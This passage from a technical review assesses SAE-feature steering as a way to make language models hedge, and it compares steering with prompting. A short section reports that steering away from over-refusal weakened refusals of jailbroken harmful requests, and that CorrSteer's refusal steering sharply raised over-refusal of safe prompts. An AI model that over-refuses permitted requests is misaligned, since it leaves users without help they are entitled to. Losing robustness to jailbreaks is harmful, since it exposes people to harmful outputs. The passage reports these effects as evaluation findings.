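On TriviaQA, the random vector achieved about three quarters of the uncertainty vector's reduction. Almost any change to an answer that is probably wrong might improve it. On the other two datasets, the uncertainty vector did more than twice as well as the random one.

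Steering doesn't give the model facts it lacks. *HACK*, another 2025 study, reports that steering corrected errors where the model had the right answer available, but not errors where it didn't. In the second case, steering can at best make the model hedge or abstain. Ji and colleagues tested only short answers, where one hedge covers one claim. In a long answer, the model would have to hedge only the doubtful sentences.

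### Competing features under uncertainty

Selective hedging needs a signal that an answer may be wrong. Sampling many answers to every question can provide one, but it is slow. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, looked for a faster signal in pairs of SAE features where one tends to be less active when the other is more active. The study compared 200 questions that Gemma-2-2B answered inconsistently with 200 that it answered consistently. This rivalry was significantly stronger for the inconsistently answered questions at two of the 13 layers tested.

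To see whether competition affects the output, Harshavardhan steered along the difference between two rival decoder vectors:

$$v = \frac{d_A - d_B}{\lVert d_A - d_B \rVert}$$

Adding $v$ favours feature A over feature B. Weak steering with $v$ changed the answer for 20% of prompts on average, compared with 14% for a random direction. With 50 prompts per pair, the difference is three prompts. Any change in the output counted, whether or not it affected correctness. The result is modest evidence that rival features influence answers, but it doesn't yet provide any that steering them improves calibration.

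A competition score predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.689. The probability of the model's most likely next token was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.808, and computing it doesn't require an SAE.

### When less uncertainty means worse calibration

Uncertainty features and error features may not be the same. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted MMLU questions by whether the model was right and whether its probabilities for the four options were concentrated or spread out. They compared each feature's activity with its activity on confident correct answers, and counted it as an uncertainty feature if it was more active on uncertain correct answers and as an error feature if it was more active on confident wrong ones. Some features met both criteria.

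In Llama 3.1 8B, setting a single uncertainty feature to zero cut accuracy by as much as 10.2 points. But a feature can predict mistakes without causing them. Suppressing an error feature usually had almost no effect on accuracy, with an average change of −0.03 points. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) supports this. In its multiple-choice tests, the effect of steering grew steadily with strength in 51.8% of cases with selected features and 46.6% with random ones.

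Patel and colleagues had better results with the features that passed both tests. After screening out those that lowered accuracy, they suppressed 55 features together. On new questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.0%, and the average entropy of its answer probabilities fell from 0.824 to 0.205. This probably made calibration worse, though they present it as an improvement, because the model's confidence rose much more than its accuracy. By a standard bound, an average entropy of 0.205 means that the model gave its chosen option an average probability of at least 85%, up from at most about 76% before suppression.

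The same features were more useful when Patel and colleagues read them without changing them. A classifier using three of them, all from layer 18, estimated the probability that each answer would be right, and the model abstained when the estimate was below 60%. It answered 53% of the questions, with an accuracy of 81%. When they instead gave the model "I don't know" as a fifth option, its accuracy was 64%, because it abstained on only 9% of questions.

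The reported totals imply that the classifier withheld about 1,980 wrong answers and about 1,330 correct ones across 7,021 questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero, withholding these answers raises the total score by about 650 points. If a wrong answer loses only half a point, withholding them lowers the total score.

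## Reducing side effects and comparing with a prompt

Anyone who wants hedged or hypothetical answers can ask for them. A prompt like "say how sure you are" takes seconds to write and doesn't need an SAE or access to the model's weights. Steering can still offer things a prompt can't. It works on base models that don't reliably follow instructions, its strength can be set to any value, and researchers can use it to test what a feature does. But if steered answers are worse than prompted ones, most users have little reason to steer.

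### How AxBench scores an answer

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared prompts, fine-tuning and steering on the same task. They took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features and used each method to get the concept into a Gemma 2 model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept ($C$), instruction-following ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero:

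$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Jørgensen and Hansen give examples from their own test, which uses the same scoring.

| Steered concept | Instruction | Answer | $C$ | $I$ | $F$ | Plain mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Say "good evening" in French | "Bonsoir", then a warning about drinking | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Poster | Review a symphony concert | A review full of posters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
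| China | Suggest places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama | A guide to Beijing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The alcohol answer scores $3 / (\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} + 1) = 1.5$. The plain mean gives the other two answers the same score, whereas the harmonic mean gives zero to the guide to Beijing, which is useless to someone visiting Alabama.

AxBench's three ratings measure how well a method adds a concept to an answer, but not whether the answer is still factually correct. For example, "The capital of Australia might be Sydney" could get the top score on all three because it is hedged, fluent and on topic.

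### Prompts against features

For each concept, Wu and colleagues steered at 14 strengths, chose the strength that worked best on five instructions, and tested it on five others. For the prompting method, they had a language model write a prompt asking for the concept and placed that prompt before each instruction. The table averages results over the two layers they tested in each model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
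|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained on labelled examples) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompts scored more than five times as high as SAE features overall, and their lead grew with model size. The SAE features' score of 0.17 is very low, equivalent to one answer in nine scoring 1.5 and the rest scoring zero.

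Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor SAE result to the automatic labels, which often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. They tried choosing the feature that best detected each concept in labelled examples, but this scored slightly lower than using the original labels. For every steering method, stronger steering lowered the instruction rating.

They do cite one success for SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used SAE features to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for matching text patterns) in code, and reported a better trade-off than the alternatives. Features may work better for suppressing a narrow behavior than for adding a concept to unrelated answers.

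### What the reply changed

Jørgensen and Hansen thought AxBench had underrated SAEs, partly because of the feature labels it used. They labelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post by topic. A feature got the label "baseball" if activity on a large share of a post's tokens predicted that tag well. They excluded tags that had too few posts, and features whose output score (a measure of the feature's direct effect on the next token) fell below a small threshold. They then took the 50 best matches between features and tags.

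They also clamped features instead of adding vectors, used sparser SAEs, and chose each feature's strength using 20 answers. They describe the separate strengths as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues say they also chose a separate strength for each concept in AxBench.

With these changes, features from several forums matched AxBench's LoRA scores of about 0.6 on Gemma-2-9B, but prompts still did better. Further tests suggested that the sparser SAEs made little difference and that filtering by output score helped only modestly, so the new labels probably account for much of the gain. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered 100 random features using the original Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to the low ones in AxBench.

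The reply shows that some SAE features steer much better than AxBench's average suggests. But its method starts from the features that best match a tag, whereas someone who wants hedging needs a feature for that specific behavior, and a good one may not exist. The tags are also mostly topics, not styles. And the method didn't steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with SAEs from Llama Scope, the collection that includes the "would have" feature.

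The automatic judge also made some mistakes. Steering a "Spain" feature made the model write a code comment in Spanish, but the judge rated the concept 0. A judge could similarly miss an indirect hedge such as "don't quote me on this".

### Aiming a vector at its effect

A feature's decoder vector may be the wrong vector to add. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B. One feature is active on the month in a date like "1st of January", but steering with its decoder vector makes the model produce digits of years, because a year often comes next.

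They measured such effects by having the model write texts with and without steering, then running both sets of texts back through the model and comparing the average activation of every SAE feature. After doing this for 50,000 steering vectors, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the changes $\hat{y}$ from a vector $x$:

$$\hat{y} = xM + b$$

To raise feature $j$, they steer with

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

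scaled to length one. Here $M_j$ is the column of $M$ for feature $j$, and it points in the direction that should raise this feature most. The offset $b$ holds the changes that tend to appear whatever vector they add, and the second term pushes against them.

The formula doesn't explicitly keep other features from changing, but Chalnev and colleagues think the training data partly does. They set the strength of each training vector so that it made the model's predictions worse by a fixed amount. A vector that disturbed many features was therefore given a low strength and had little measured effect on any one of them, so $M_j$ favours directions that raise the target with less disturbance. Solving the equation directly for a vector that changes only the target gave worse results on all nine topics they tested.

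For the main test, the base model generated 32 tokens after the prompt "I think", and GPT-4o-mini rated whether the text was on the chosen topic and whether it was coherent. The score is the product of these two ratings, each scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives each method's score at its best steering strength.

| Target | Difference of means | SAE feature | Targeted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
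| Wedding | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Praise | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| French | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Mean of all nine | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The targeted vector was best on seven of the nine topics, and on eight of nine in Gemma-2-9B. These are large gains, but some of the coherence may be an artefact of the rating. Steering with only the second term raised the coherence rating from 0.64 to 0.72 but filled the texts with proper names, which Chalnev and colleagues suspect the judge may have rewarded. They didn't test factual accuracy or instruction-tuned models.

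This method could suit hypotheticals, because it looks for a vector that makes the model write text that activates the "would have" feature. But if that feature responds only to the phrase "would have", the targeted vector will also steer the model toward the phrase rather than toward hypotheticals in general.

### Choosing features by correct answers

*CorrSteer* (2025) selects features that are more active when the model answers correctly. For each feature, it correlates the highest activation among an answer's generated tokens with correctness across many answers. It steers only on generated tokens, with a strength equal to the feature's average activation on correct answers. A final stage discards selected features that don't improve the results when steered.

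Steering one feature per layer raised Gemma-2-2B's MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%. Fine-tuning reached 55.8% but changed many more answers.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed | Share of changes that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 55.5% | 879 | 21% |
| Fine-tuning | 55.8% | 2,724 | 41% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives about 185 newly wrong answers for steering and about 1,120 for fine-tuning. This sixfold difference doesn't show in the accuracy scores because fine-tuning also corrected more answers.

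The gain could come from better formatting instead of better use of knowledge. To test this, the researchers removed features whose labels concerned structure or formatting and steered with the rest. Accuracy was still 55.1%, which preserves 89% of the gain. This is some evidence against a formatting effect, but it depends on the labels, and a feature labeled with a subject may also help the model give a clean answer. The random control doesn't rule out a formatting effect either, because steering with randomly chosen features gave 6.3% accuracy, which is also below the guessing rate and probably reflects unreadable answers.

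This approach could work for hedging with a different measure of success. An answer would count as a success if it was correct and unhedged, or wrong and hedged. The method would then look for features that are active when hedges are in the right places. It would need a lot of data, since performance on the existing tasks didn't level off until about 4,000 examples.

### Steering only where it is needed

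Another way to limit side effects is to leave most tokens alone. A gate $g(h)$, between 0 and 1, decides how much of the push each token gets:

$$h' = h + g(h)\, c\, d_i$$

The simplest gate applies steering only where the feature is already active. Like multiplying the feature's activation, this protects plain factual text but can't make the model start a hypothetical.

A gate can also depend on something other than the steered feature, as in two existing methods described in *GAPS* (2026). CAST opens the gate when the residual stream points closely enough towards a chosen "condition" direction, and DSAS sets the strength from the output of a trained classifier. Both still add the whole vector once the gate opens, whereas the new method in *GAPS* also selects which numbers in the vector to change.

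For hedging, it is natural to steer only when the answer is probably wrong. Ji and colleagues' method does this, and it spoiled few correct answers. The benefit depends on how well the gate separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that steering every question would spoil 10% of the correct answers. If the gate turns steering on for a fifth of the correct answers, and these are no easier to spoil than the others, the loss falls to 2%. The real loss could be larger, because a gate tends to turn steering on for difficult questions, where a correct answer may be easier to disturb.

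A gate controls where steering applies, but doesn't change what the steering vector contains. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) combines a gate for each token with a direction built from the few SAE features most specific to the target behaviour. This direction should carry less unrelated information than a difference of means. That's plausible, but AxBench found differences of means more effective than single SAE features, so the new direction may also steer less effectively.

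### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing thousands of features is slow. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether simple statistics can predict which features will steer with few side effects. The statistics include how often a feature is active, how close its decoder vector is to others, and how strongly that vector directly affects next-token scores.

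Duan measured two properties for 300 features in each of four models. *Stability* is how closely the changes in next-token scores align across contexts, where 1 means that they all lie along one line. *Collateral* is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the next-token scores. A regression trained on some features then predicted which of the others would be clean or messy. The table compares those two groups on new texts, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

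| Model | Stability: clean / messy | Collateral: clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.61 / 0.54* | 3.49 / 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 / 0.80* | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.45* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.28* |

In Llama, side effects were about a quarter lower for the features predicted to be clean than for the messy ones, but the features' effects were no more consistent. The most useful statistic was closeness to other decoder vectors in GPT-2-small and the direct effect on next-token scores in Llama. Anyone using this method on a new model would first need to steer a sample of its features to fit the regression.

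The pushes were also very weak. Duan added each decoder vector once, at a single token. By comparison, Chalnev and colleagues got their best result for London, in the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with a strength of 100 at every token. A feature that has few side effects under a small push may have more under one large enough to change the style. In GPT-2-small, the advantage in collateral had already weakened when Duan doubled the push. The method may help shorten a list of candidates, but they would still need to be tested at the strength someone plans to use.

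### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether features that people can understand are easier to steer with. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and gave each SAE an interpretability score and a steering score. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict from a feature's description which texts activate it. The steering score comes from AxBench.

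The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.30. If we ignore ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs and disappeared for those with many active features.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33, compared with 0.23 when they selected by output score. They tried several groups of features and kept the one that steered best, so some of the gain may come from picking the best of several results.

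They report that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanishes after selection, with a correlation of −0.07. But that figure compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the final steering score. More interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher scores, which left less room for a large percentage gain, so they could gain less and still steer better at the end. It is safer to conclude that interpretability is a weak guide to steering and that measuring a feature's effect is more useful.

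### Three kinds of specificity

A steering method is *specific* if it changes only what it is meant to change. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three parts. Their example is steering a model to stop refusing harmless requests, such as a request for instructions on making a prop knife for a play. The last column applies the same idea to hedging.

| Kind | What should stay the same | Their test | A test for hedging |
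|---|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K | Coherence and factual accuracy |
| Control | Behaviour closely related to the target | Refusal of harmful requests | Plain answers to questions the model reliably gets right |
| Robust | The related behaviour under unusual prompts | Harmful requests with a jailbreak, a text designed to defeat refusals | The same plain answers when the user expresses doubt |

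One study tested five steering methods, none of them based on SAEs, on four instruction-tuned models. One method made Llama-8B answer all the harmless requests in a hard test set, up from 43%. MMLU accuracy fell by only one point, and safety on ordinary harmful requests fell by three. But when the harmful requests included jailbreaks, steering reduced the share of safe responses from 55% to 30%. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 5 to 30 points, even though the steering was designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

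SAE features can have a similar problem. When *CorrSteer* steered Gemma-2-2B to refuse harmful requests, over-refusal on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that look dangerous, rose from 2.4% to 21.9%, although it stayed at zero for some kinds of safe prompt. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed within a quarter of a point of its original value, so testing general knowledge alone would not have revealed the over-refusal.

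For hedging, the related behaviour is answering plainly when the model can answer correctly. Steering a feature could leave MMLU accuracy unchanged but still make the model write "water might boil at 100 °C at sea level".

### When to prompt and when to steer

Given this evidence, a prompt is the sensible default, and steering needs a specific reason.

1. **Try a prompt first.** Write two or three versions and measure both the style and the accuracy. In the Auto Steer comparison, asking for a style didn't lower average accuracy, while steering did. If a prompt gives enough of the style, use it.

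2. **Decide whether steering has a purpose.** Good reasons include studying what a feature does, using a base model, and suppressing a habit that persists despite instructions. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which most commercial services don't offer.

3. **Choose candidates by their effects.** Use labels and activating texts to find features, then keep those that produce the style on several new prompts. If a feature recognises the style but doesn't produce it, try a targeted vector.

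4. **Compare at equal strength of style.** Adjust the coefficient until the steered answers contain about as many hedges per 100 words as the prompted ones. Otherwise steering may look worse only because it changes more, or safer only because it does less. Include random directions of the same length.

5. **Test the facts on the same questions.** Decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable. If steering changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of questions, with gains and losses about equal, it takes about 430 questions to measure the difference in accuracy to within ±3 points. Count newly wrong answers separately, and check that hedges fall more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

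6. **Test related behaviour and unusual prompts.** Include questions with certain answers, requests the model should refuse, long answers, and users who push back.

7. **If a test fails, change one thing at a time.** Lower the coefficient first, then try a gate or another feature. Repeat the tests on new questions, because a setting chosen to pass the old ones may fail elsewhere. If no setting passes, use the prompt.
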